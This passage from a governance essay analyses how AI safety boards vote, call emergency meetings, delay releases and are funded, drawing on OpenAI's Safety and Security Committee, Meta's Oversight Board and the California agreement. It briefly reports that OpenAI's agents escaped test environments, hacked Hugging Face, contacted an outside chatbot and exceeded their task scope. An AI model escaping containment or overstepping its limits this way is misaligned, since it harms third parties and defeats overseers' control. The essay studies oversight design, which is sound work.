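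If the default applies and Class A holders vote 60% to 40% for a proposal, the founders' votes split the same way and the proposal passes with 60% overall. In effect, the other shareholders decide when the founders disagree. In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer writes that this surprised him and admits that he would not have thought to let the public break the tie.

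If the share abstained whenever the founders disagreed, no proposal that needs a majority of all possible votes could pass, because the remaining shares have only 49.9%. Splitting the votes in proportion avoids this, but it also lets a few voters decide how the founders' 50.1% is cast when turnout is low. Libnanews reports that the default is subject to a quorum, perhaps for this reason.

Some of the founders' decisions have a higher threshold, so a second default is needed for cases in which most founders agree but too few to meet it. If five votes are necessary and only four founders are in favour, following the public shareholders could let those shareholders approve something that the founders had failed to approve under their own rules. If the higher threshold is meant to protect the status quo, casting the share's votes against the proposal would be safer.

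Under Anthropic's two tie-breaking rules, a split among the directors before the offering strengthened management, while a split among the founders strengthens outside shareholders. Neither rule would suit decisions about a dangerous release, since both groups can profit from it. Safety boards can still learn from the drafters, who considered deadlock before it happened and wrote down who would benefit.

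### Calling a meeting in an emergency

Regular meetings are too slow for some safety decisions. Meta's Oversight Board meets annually and can hold special meetings "in emergency or exceptional cases". Its 2023 bylaws required at least eight weeks' written notice for in-person meetings and two days' notice for remote ones, unless there was an imminent emergency. The notice had to give the date, time, place and purpose, and members had to confirm they had received it.

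Stating a meeting's purpose in advance prevents a chair from raising an important decision without warning when its opponents are away. Two days' notice would probably be enough for a planned release if the members already had the test results, but it could be too long if people were already using a released model to attack hospitals.

Schuett and colleagues point out that a board can't respond adequately to emergencies if it can't call special meetings, or can call them only at the company's request. They suggest listing events that would trigger a meeting, such as the planned deployment of a new model. A safety board could add a serious security breach or a test result above an agreed threshold. Its rules should also let a small number of members, perhaps two, call a meeting without management's consent. If only the chair could call one, the company could prevent a meeting by persuading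 one person that nothing was urgent.

The board also needs a quorum it can reach at short notice. Collecting votes by email may not work for a board committee. Under Delaware law, directors can normally act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing, so one missing reply would block the decision.

An external board could instead keep a rotating panel of three members on call at all times. With the probabilities used earlier, a panel that needs two votes to order a delay would hold back 65% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, which is slightly worse than the full board's 68% and 6%. The panel's decision could lapse after a few days unless the full board confirmed it, which would limit the damage from a mistaken vote.

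Letting the same panel approve releases is risky. A company in a hurry could call a competitor's launch an emergency, wait until three sympathetic members were on duty, and get the release approved. Emergency powers should therefore only allow the panel to hold a model back or restrict it.

### What outvoted members can do

A board's decision to approve a release doesn't show how many members objected or why. A 5–4 approval should worry the company's directors much more than a 9–0 approval, even though both allow the release. Members who lose a vote can have their disagreement recorded, explain it in writing, ask for a second review or resign.

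Recording how each member voted is the simplest of these. It lets outsiders check whether someone always sides with the company, and it gives members a reason to prepare properly. But the company could also use the record to decide whom to replace, which is a serious drawback when terms are short or the company has a say in renewals. The board could publish the vote count immediately and the names later, for example after the members' terms end.

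Schuett and colleagues ask which decisions a board should document and who should have access, but don't recommend a rule for recording votes. Members of Meta's Oversight Board receive minutes within a week. The board doesn't publish them, although it has sometimes let reporters attend meetings. A published summary of discussions, like the one Google planned for its council, is less useful than a vote count, because whoever writes the summary can describe a close vote as broad agreement.

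A minority opinion records the reasons for a dissent, which a vote count does not show. Meta's Oversight Board has often included a minority's view in its published decisions without naming the members who held it. A safety board's dissents would be most useful if they were specific. Directors could do little with "the release is reckless", but if the dissenters wrote that testers had spent only two days trying to get around the safeguards, the directors could check that claim and order more tests. If the model later caused harm, the company could also review which warnings the majority had dismissed. The board could keep dangerous technical details in a confidential annex.

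Dissent can also weaken the board's position if the company's right to override it is badly designed. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a contract that lets the company's directors override a decision by the same majority as the ethics board. If a five-member ethics board votes 3–2 for a delay, five out of seven directors can override it. A 4–1 vote would require six directors, and a unanimous vote all seven. Members who oppose a delay would know that their dissent makes an override easier, and their colleagues might press them to hide it. A fixed threshold for overrides would avoid this.

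Giving a minority the right to force a second review has more effect on the outcome. The US Supreme Court has a similar rule, under which four of the nine justices can agree to take up a case, although it normally takes five to decide it. On a safety board of five, three votes could delay a model, while two votes for delay would require a second group to examine it before release.

With the earlier probabilities, exactly two members vote for delay in 23% of dangerous cases and 20% of safe ones. Suppose five new reviewers, who judge independently and are just as accurate, then decide these cases by simple majority. Together, the two reviews delay 84% of dangerous models and 7% of safe ones. Letting two votes delay a model outright would stop somewhat more dangerous models (91%) but also far more safe ones (26%).

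The drawback is that the company has to wait for a second review of a fifth of its safe models, and the board has to find five more experts. The calculation also depends heavily on the second group working from its own evidence, because the same members rereading the same documents will probably vote the same way. A minority should therefore have to name the test or question that the second review would examine, and the reviewers should be people who did not take part in the first vote. Limiting how often members can use the right would discourage one faction from sending every model to a second review.

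Board members can resign in protest without a special rule, and Schuett and colleagues note that even a threat to resign can put pressure on the company. But a member can carry out the threat only once, and leaving usually makes the board less cautious. If two members of a board of five resign because the other three keep approving risky models, no dissenters will be left to vote on the next one.

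The effect of a mass resignation on a pending release depends on the default rule. If enough members leave, the board loses its quorum. A company that needs the board's approval then can't release the model until it finds new members. But if the company can release the model unless the board objects, the resignations leave the board unable to stop it, and the members would do better to stay until after the vote.

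## The power to delay a model release

Voting rules only affect a release if the company has to wait for the result. If the board can only advise, the company can release a model immediately even after a unanimous vote against it. With delay authority, the board can hold the model back until the company has dealt with stated safety concerns. With a veto, it can refuse the release permanently, even if the company fixes everything the board objected to. A board could also have the power to halt training or internal use, which would cover models the company isn't ready to release or never plans to release.

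A long enough delay has the same effect as a veto. With roughly 110 days between major releases, a 30-day hold takes up about 27% of the time a model would be the company's newest. After a four-month hold, the company may have a successor ready and no reason to release the old model.

### The steps of a hold

In the earlier cyber example, the hypothetical company's safety board could recommend stronger safeguards but not insist on them. Suppose the company now gives the board the power to delay a release. The charter first has to define a trigger for review that management can't easily avoid. If the board only reviews "major" releases, the company can avoid a review by calling a new model an update. The charter could instead require a review whenever tests put a model in tier 2 or above, or whenever a serious security incident occurs.

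The company would then have to hand over its evidence, say 21 days before the planned launch. This should include the raw test records and the outside security firm's report, because the research team's summary left out successful attacks that the team had discarded. The 21 days should start only when the evidence is complete. If the records arrive ten days late, the launch moves back ten days, so the company gains nothing by withholding them.

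If enough members vote for a hold, the board should write down the conditions for ending it. It might ask the company to repeat the test with the security firm's tools and to show that only vetted customers can reach the model's cyber functions. If the company does this in 20 days and the board takes a week to check the results, the hold lasts 27 days. The board shouldn't be able to add conditions later unless new evidence turns up, because it could otherwise keep adding them to block the release indefinitely. The board could also limit the hold to the cyber functions and let the company release the rest of the model.

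The charter must also specify who can override the safety board. If the chief executive can, the hold is little more than advice. The board of directors is a better choice, and the charter could require the directors to publish their reasons for an override and then wait 14 days before the release. That would give members of the safety board time to object publicly, and a regulator or court time to act.

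The blueprint for a centralised AGI project comes closest of the published designs to a full procedure, because it specifies what triggers a halt and what ends it. Jordan's risk groups also provide a clear trigger.

Other proposals mostly mention the power to delay a release without explaining how it would work. Tiell and his co-authors leave the details to the organisation, and the veto in *SCOR* is part of an invented scenario. Schuett and colleagues discuss quorums, special meetings and overrides at length, but as options for boards in general, not as a procedure for holding back a model.

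### Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

A company can also avoid a review by treating the first use of a model as a test. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

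Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that they had included results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. A charter could rule this out by requiring the board's approval before anyone outside the two companies uses a model, even in a small test.

### OpenAI's committee gains the power to delay

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began as an advisory body. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, the committee was to make recommendations to the full board of directors, with the first set due in 90 days. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first four members.

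On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board of directors. Altman was no longer a member, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would be the chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

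OpenAI's leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with the authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". This wording does not make clear whether the committee could delay a release alone or would need the other directors' support. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had this authority and did not mention the full board.

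The announcement set no time limit for a hold. *OpenAI founds independent body*, from heise online, reported that the committee would have 90 days to act, but the 90 days were the length of its first review of OpenAI's safety practices.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. If the committee does nothing, a release that leadership has approved presumably goes ahead.

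### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. These gave the committee's power to delay a model release a legal basis outside the company.

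OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on behalf of the nonprofit. Under the memorandum, the committee can order safety measures as strong as stopping a model's release, even when the model is within the risk limits that would normally let it go out. A model can therefore pass every test in OpenAI's own framework and still be held back. This matters because the framework's writers can only set thresholds for dangers they have thought of.

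The agreement also requires a contract between the foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right is potentially stronger than a power to halt releases, because a model can't be released until the committee approves it. However, the right has to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, when management made the decisions and the committee oversaw them, so it may add very little.

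Another clause requires the directors of OpenAI Group and the members of the committee to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If holding back a release costs $500 million in sales, the directors can't lawfully count the lost profit as a reason against it, though they could argue that the money would have served the mission.

Under the Delaware terms, the committee has the same power to halt releases and stays with the nonprofit, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

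The California agreement leaves most steps of a hold open:

| Step | Terms of the California agreement |
|---|---|
| What triggers a review | The committee oversees safety and security in "model development and deployment"; no specific trigger |
| What evidence the committee gets | The chair may attend OpenAI Group's board meetings and receives the information its directors receive; no deadline before a launch |
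| Who votes | The committee; no voting rule |
| How long a hold lasts | No limit |
| What ends a hold | No stated condition |
| Who can override it | No override clause |

Two other documents may fill some of these gaps: the resolution of 15 September 2024, in which the nonprofit's directors gave the committee its powers, and the contract with OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups to monitor OpenAI's restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant parts of the contract.

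It is also unclear how well the agreement protects the committee's power. The agreement states that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, but also that the foundation will notify California's attorney general before any material change to that authority. OpenAI could argue that it may reduce the committee's powers as long as it gives notice, while the attorney general could answer that this would break the promise that the committee will keep its authority. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can terminate the agreement alone.

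The agreement also does not mention stopping a training run. The strongest measure it names is halting a release. The approval right could still extend to training runs, because it covers safety practices in model development as well as deployment.

### Directors on both boards

When OpenAI announced the independent committee in 2024, heise online objected that all its members were also directors of OpenAI, so it was unclear how the committee could be independent. By contrast, the members of Meta's Oversight Board held no other positions at Meta.

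Part of this objection applies to any board committee, since outsiders could only advise it. Directors who are not employees can also be independent of management. The more serious problem is that a director who has just approved a business plan may have to vote on a delay that would ruin it.

Since the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group have had separate boards, but most of the same people sit on both. The agreements bar the chair of the Safety and Security Committee from OpenAI Group's board, and they gave the foundation a year to have a second director who was not on that board. Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, became that second director in September 2026. He also joined the committee, and the foundation made him a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board.

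*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company, counts 11 directors at the foundation. All except Kolter and Christiano also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so any other committee member must be on both boards. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still on the committee, OpenAI Group directors hold three of its five votes.

The overlap also affects enforcement. If OpenAI Group ignored a hold, the foundation could sue under its contract or replace the company's directors. But nine of the foundation's 11 directors would be acting against a board they also sit on. California's attorney general could go to court instead, though only after learning about the breach.

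Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit business.

Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI is some evidence against this. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that its requests for more information before a final review had also caused delays at other times, and that there had been no pushback.

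The committee has therefore used its authority to delay releases, at least in a weak sense, since Kolter described requests rather than orders. The public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what ended them. Nobody at OpenAI resisted, so his testimony also doesn't show what would happen if management refused.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI held back models or training several times in 2026. The first hold followed an existing rule in the company's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold for a dangerous capability, regardless of release plans. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had critical cyber capabilities and that it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model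 citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The second hold came after OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it was tightening its security. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and had launched Astra by 11 September.

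OpenAI restarted training before it had finished rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached a critical level, because the existing version contained no safeguards for such models. So nobody outside the company could compare Astra's safeguards with a standard written beforehand. OpenAI could have avoided this by making the new framework a condition for ending the hold.

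On 20 September an agent in another training run got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months and resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the new agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks, ITPro reported.

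The available accounts don't show whether the committee or management ordered any of these holds. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI writes that "we" paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and describes the committee as overseeing the company's risk determinations. For the earlier delay of OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025, the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that the company wanted more safety tests, but it also doesn't identify who made the decision.

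Management probably made most of these decisions, since the Preparedness Framework assigns them to OpenAI's leadership. The committee may have asked for a hold privately or threatened to order one. The 2026 pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a costly delay, but not that the committee can impose one.

The attack on Hugging Face also shows that a power limited to releases is too narrow, because the agents came from an internal test. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's technical report, writes that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that the test did not have to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Hugging Face's investigators traced the agents' actions back to 9 July.

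A committee with power over internal testing could have blocked the tests from resuming until OpenAI understood how the agents had crashed the server. But someone would have had to tell it about the crash, and there is no public evidence that anyone did. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation into the attack.

A committee also can't act fast enough to stop a run in progress. California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape on 20 September within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Calling a meeting could easily take longer. Staff on duty or an automatic system should therefore have the power to stop a run, and the committee should decide when it may resume.

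### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. He did not sue for breach of the 2025 agreement, and the complaint's introduction mentions neither the agreement nor the Safety and Security Committee.

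In the complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and repeatedly breaking its internal policies. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

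Bonta may not have relied on the agreement because a breach would be hard to prove. He would have to show, for example, that OpenAI took away the committee's authority, or that directors put profit ahead of the mission in a safety decision. The best evidence would probably be the minutes of private meetings. To prove a public nuisance, he can instead use what the agents did. The agreement doesn't prevent such a lawsuit, because it preserves both sides' rights in other litigation.

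The court could restrict OpenAI more than the committee is known to have done. The state wants an injunction and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would come to only $400,000, although it could count violations differently, for example by counting one for each customer OpenAI misled. An injunction would probably matter more, because it could forbid certain kinds of testing until OpenAI improves its safeguards.

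### Delay compared with a veto

The main argument for letting a board delay releases is that a company is more likely to accept this power. In the earlier example of a five-member board, a simple majority rule holds back 6% of safe models, and a rule that requires only two votes holds back 26%. A company with a major release every 110 days launches about 3.3 models a year. If nearly all of them are safe and each hold lasts 30 days, holds on safe models would add up to an average of about 6 days a year under the majority rule and about 26 days under the two-vote rule.

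| Votes needed | Cost of mistaken vetoes | Cost of mistaken 30-day holds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | One safe model every five years | 6 days of delay a year |
| 2 of 5 | Almost one safe model a year | 26 days of delay a year |

Few companies would let two people cancel almost one good model a year. They might tolerate 26 days of delay, especially if they can shorten the holds by sending better evidence. A board might therefore get a lower voting threshold in exchange for its veto, and so catch more dangerous models.

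Members should also find it easier to vote for a delay than to cancel a release, since a mistaken delay lasts only a few weeks. A member who is only 30% sure that a model is dangerous may hesitate to cancel it, but has good reason to ask for another test.

One objection to holds that expire automatically is that a company can wait them out. If a flaw takes 60 days to fix and the hold ends after 30, the company can wait instead of fixing it. The charter can prevent this by making the hold last until the company meets the stated conditions. The board would then need a deadline for checking the company's evidence, so that it can't extend a hold by doing nothing. Alternatively, the charter could let the board renew holds, but four 30-day holds in a row last 120 days, longer than the usual gap between releases, so a company that refuses to accept a veto may also object to renewable holds.

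Another objection is that rivals will carry on while one company pauses. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. In September, Altman told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that getting competitors to agree may be difficult.

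This objection is stronger for some dangers than for others. If two companies have models that are equally good at hacking, holding one back protects the public only until the other is released. The delay may still give software companies a few weeks to fix vulnerabilities, but the benefit shrinks quickly. If a model has a fault of its own, like GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within the scope of its tasks, a rival's launch does not make it safer to release. Competition is a stronger argument against a veto than against a delay, since a company would lose more customers if it could never release the model.

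The most serious objection is that the company can keep using the model internally during a hold. Its researchers might use the model to write code or build its successor, perhaps with fewer safeguards than customers would get. A longer hold could increase the company's lead over everyone else without making anyone safer. The separate board that Stix and colleagues proposed would oversee internal use.

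OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to models that the company uses internally. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, mostly covers models it releases to others, as Not For Private Gain points out. OpenAI faces penalties under California law for violating the newer framework, so its legally enforceable commitments cover less internal use than its voluntary ones. An expert panel convened by California's governor has since recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown of dangerous systems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

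A safety board could limit internal use by attaching conditions to each hold. During a hold, it might let the company use the model only for tests the board has requested, on computers without internet access. This would remove most of the advantage of keeping a dangerous model in-house and give the company a stronger reason to fix it quickly. It would also make holds more burdensome, so a company that accepts the board's power to delay releases because the burden seems small might refuse these conditions.

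## Funding, pay and staff

A board that can hold back a model needs staff to check the company's evidence, and it usually pays them with the company's money. A budget of $20 million a year is a small expense for a large developer, but it may be the board's entire income. The company can therefore use funding to pressure the board with little effect on its own finances.

### How money becomes leverage

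The most obvious way to punish a board is to cut its grant. If a safety board orders a hold in October, the company can halve the next year's grant in January and blame a savings programme. Outsiders would struggle to prove that the hold was the real reason.

A company can put as much pressure on a board by delaying the renewal of its funding as by cutting it. If the board's money runs out on 31 December and the company hasn't promised more by October, the board has to decide which staff to dismiss, and the best of them will look for other jobs. The company can keep negotiating until the board has voted on a disputed launch.

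Fees can put pressure on evaluators even when developers make no threats. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs, according to Jefferson Public Radio. For example, an evaluator that earns $2 million per test and does three tests a year for one developer could lose $6 million a year by writing one harsh report.

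Schuett and colleagues propose that the company pay a trust several years in advance to reduce its financial leverage over the board. Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to make their funding irrevocable, so that a company can't take money back after a decision it dislikes. But an irrevocable payment doesn't oblige the company to make another one, so a board also needs enough money to outlast a dispute.

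### What each funding plan costs

The table uses a budget of $20 million a year, the figure that Schuett and colleagues report for Meta's Oversight Board.

| Plan | What the payers provide | When a company has leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Annual grant | $20 million a year from the company | At every renewal |
| Prepaid trust | $100 million for five years | Increasingly, as the money runs out |
| Endowment | $500 million once, with a 4% yearly draw | When investment losses or extra work leave the board short |
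| Philanthropy | $20 million a year from donors | Rarely, unless the donors have ties to the company |
| Pooled levy | $5 million a year from each of four companies | When it can leave, or persuade the others to pay less |
| Fees set by a state | Whatever the state charges | When it can influence legislators or officials |

Five years of funding costs $100 million if interest on the unspent money roughly covers rising costs. If costs rise by 3% a year and the money earns nothing, the total is about $106 million.

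A board with four years of money left can ignore most threats, but in the fifth year it is in the same position as a board with an annual grant. The company could avoid this by adding $20 million every year, so that the trust always starts the year with enough money for five. After the first payment, this costs no more per year than an annual grant. If the company stopped paying, the board would still have about four years to find other money, and outsiders would know about the missed payment long before the board closed.

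An endowment is a fund that a body invests permanently, spending only part of it each year. A $500 million endowment has to earn at least 4% a year after inflation and fees to pay out $20 million a year indefinitely. If it earned 2%, it would run out after about 35 years. A sudden loss is a more immediate problem. If the investments fell by 30%, a 4% draw would provide only $14 million, and the board might have to ask the company for the other $6 million.

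The company also shouldn't endow the board with company stock. A hold on an important model could lower the share price, so the board's votes could affect its own income.

Some developers could easily afford an endowment. Investors paid about $93.5 billion for the shares in Anthropic's public offering, and a $500 million endowment would be about 0.5% of that. A better objection than cost is that nobody yet knows how to design a good safety board, and an endowment would keep a bad one going for decades. For a first attempt, a five-year fund with yearly top-ups seems more sensible.

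### Meta's payments to the Oversight Board

Meta has funded its Oversight Board through a trust since the start. In December 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed an initial $130 million. It expected this to cover offices, staff and travel for about six years (*An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*, 2019). Each year, the board would submit a budget for the trust to approve.

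In July 2022 Meta committed another $150 million over three years, according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). The Oversight Board confirmed that both contributions were irrevocable and reserved for its work.

By April 2024 the board was nevertheless planning to cut jobs, according to a Washington Post report cited in Quartz's *Meta's Oversight Board for controversial content is planning layoffs, report says*. Stephen Neal, the trust's chair, writes in the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that Meta contributed $30 million in 2024 to keep the board running through 2027, and that the board made "targeted budget cuts". Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) describes the 2024 commitment as at least $30 million a year for three years. Neal is more directly involved in the funding, but his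 account doesn't rule out further instalments.

This history suggests the board cost much more than $20 million a year. At $20 million a year, the first $280 million would have lasted from 2020 through 2033, but the trust needed another payment to get through 2027. If Meta contributed $310 million in total and the trust spends it all by the end of 2027, the average is about $39 million a year. At that cost, a board would need roughly $195 million for five years, or an endowment of nearly $1 billion.

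In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, from unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Meta had also told members that it might stop funding the board after 2028, and staff expected another round of layoffs. Meta and the board were negotiating over the board's future.

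Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, cites an Engadget report that Meta had paid only half of a reduced sum for 2028 while these talks continued. The main weakness of a multi-year promise is that the company can still withhold what it hasn't paid, because money becomes irrevocable only once the trust has it.

On 28 May 2026 the Oversight Board announced that Meta had committed enough to fund it through 2028. Its co-chair Paolo Carozza gave no amount in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, but Reuters reported $13 million. That may be the missing half of the board's 2028 funding, which would bring the year's total to about $26 million, or it may be all the money for that year, which would be about a third of the board's average annual spending.

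It is hard to tell whether this dependence has changed the board's decisions. Kate Klonick, a law professor who chronicled the board's creation, thinks it has. In December 2025 she said in Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that the funding structure limits members' "willingness to push back". In January 2025 Meta surprised the board by loosening its hate speech rules and changing its approach to fact-checking, and the board first responded by welcoming the fact-checking changes.

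But in April 2025 the board sharply criticised the same changes, so its members were willing to challenge a major decision by their only funder. Meta cut the board's funding the following year, possibly as a punishment, but Meta was also looking for savings to pay for AI infrastructure.

The board's experience also shows that a company's leverage goes beyond funding. Platformer's sources said that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. The board also wanted to work for AI companies, but according to Tolomia this would require changes to its legal documents, and Meta had not moved the process forward. A trust for a safety board should therefore allow the trustees to spend the money on similar work for other companies if the founding company withdraws, because the board could otherwise have money it cannot lawfully spend.

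### What members earn

Axon paid the members of its ethics board $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, plus travel expenses. With two official meetings a year, each member could earn $15,000, and the fees for the whole board came to less than $200,000. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries. Even at $100,000 each, 22 members would cost $2.2 million a year.

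A member with a small fee has less to lose by resigning. The nine members of Axon's board who resigned over the taser drones each gave up at most $15,000 a year. A member of Meta's board who resigned at the start of a three-year term would give up at least $300,000. Klonick says that for many members of Meta's board the job is "just a very nice paycheck". The Axon resignations are only weak evidence that small fees make resigning easier, because Axon had also been unusually blatant in ignoring its members.

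Low fees would make it hard to recruit members for a safety board, because few people would spend two days a week reading test records for $15,000 a year. Schuett and colleagues think that paying only expenses, or nothing, is reasonable only for a part-time or light-touch board, and that full-time members need proper pay. If only people with other income can afford to serve, the board may also have many consultants and executives whose main employers do business with AI companies.

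A company can pay board members well without gaining much influence over them if it gives up control of their pay. The trust could set each member's salary at the start of a term and pay it regardless of the member's decisions. The US Constitution protects federal judges similarly by forbidding pay cuts while they are in office. All members should earn the same, apart from a fixed supplement for the chair, so that nobody can earn a bonus for being cooperative.

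Board members on fixed pay can still be tempted to seek another term. A second term on Meta's board pays at least another $300,000, which strengthens the case for limiting members to a single long term.

Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to have a financial interest in the company, so it can't pay them in shares. The trust's special share earns no dividends, so money for any trustee fees or advisers has to come from another source.

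Choosing directors doesn't require a large budget, but trustees could need millions of dollars to get their own technical advice about a model. If Anthropic had to approve that expense, it could block the advice by refusing to pay, without overruling the trustees. A prepaid fund that the trustees control would prevent this.

### Staff, lawyers and outside reviewers

Members' pay would probably be a small part of a safety board's spending. The budget below uses invented figures and totals $20 million for a board that reviews four major releases a year.

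| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 part-time members at $200,000 | $2 million |
| Technical staff | 16 people at $500,000 | $8 million |
| Secretariat | 10 people at $200,000 | $2 million |
| Outside reviewers | 4 releases at $1 million | $4 million |
| Independent lawyers | Advice and a reserve for lawsuits | $2 million |
| Facilities | Secure offices and computers for tests | $2 million |

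If the company cut this budget by 20%, the board could keep all its members and employees by giving up its outside reviewers. The board would look the same to the public but rely more on the company's own tests. Publishing a breakdown of the board's spending would reveal such a change. The IFRS Foundation (2026), which oversees the writing of international accounting standards, now publishes its expenses separately for each of its boards.

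The secretariat prepares cases so members can spend their time on decisions. Meta's Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, or about 25,000 for each of its 22 members, and issued 65 decisions. A safety board would have far fewer cases, but each might come with thousands of pages of test records. The secretariat would need to organise these and ask the company for anything missing.

Staff can also check what happens after a decision. The Oversight Board has a data team that tracks whether Meta follows its recommendations, and it requires proof from the company. When Meta relaxed its rules on the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", the team used a library of Meta's content to measure how use of the word changed. A safety board's staff could test whether the safeguards a company promised still work three months after a release.

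At Axon, the Policing Project facilitated meetings, carried out research and drafted reports for the ethics board. Its staff worked for a university centre, so Axon could not dismiss them. An internal board whose secretariat is on the company's payroll would have trouble giving its staff the same protection.

The board also needs lawyers who don't work for the company. If the company breaks its contract, those lawyers may have only days to seek a court order. A board funded by an annual grant would be suing the company that decides whether to renew the grant, and might run out of money before the case ended. A reserve held in the trust would make the threat of a lawsuit more believable.

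Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could hire law or consulting firms, commission auditors, or work with academics who try to break a model's safeguards. But they doubt this would always add much, because a company willing to have an outside audit can order one itself, and the board would then pay a lot to check the same work again.

This objection is incomplete because an auditor's incentives depend on who hires it. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to please it, as Saurous's remark suggests. If the safety board chooses and pays the auditor and receives the report first, the auditor's next contract depends on the board instead. The total cost doesn't have to rise if this audit replaces the company's own. The company would still have to give the auditor access to the model, so the board's contract should include a right to bring in reviewers.

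### Money from donors, industry or the state

Schuett and colleagues say philanthropists are the only plausible alternative to company funding. Donations would remove most of the company's financial leverage over the board but give some to the donors. A donor might own shares in the developer or a rival, or might believe that all frontier development should stop. The company could then dismiss the board's hold as driven by the donor's politics, even if there was good evidence for it.

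Donors can also fail to provide money they have promised. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable Future Fund could not pay many of its promised grants, including some for AI safety. A board could limit this risk by taking no more than a quarter of its budget from any one donor and asking for several years' funding in advance. Donors also shouldn't know about pending cases. A more basic disadvantage of philanthropy is that charities would be paying to control risks that a profitable company creates.

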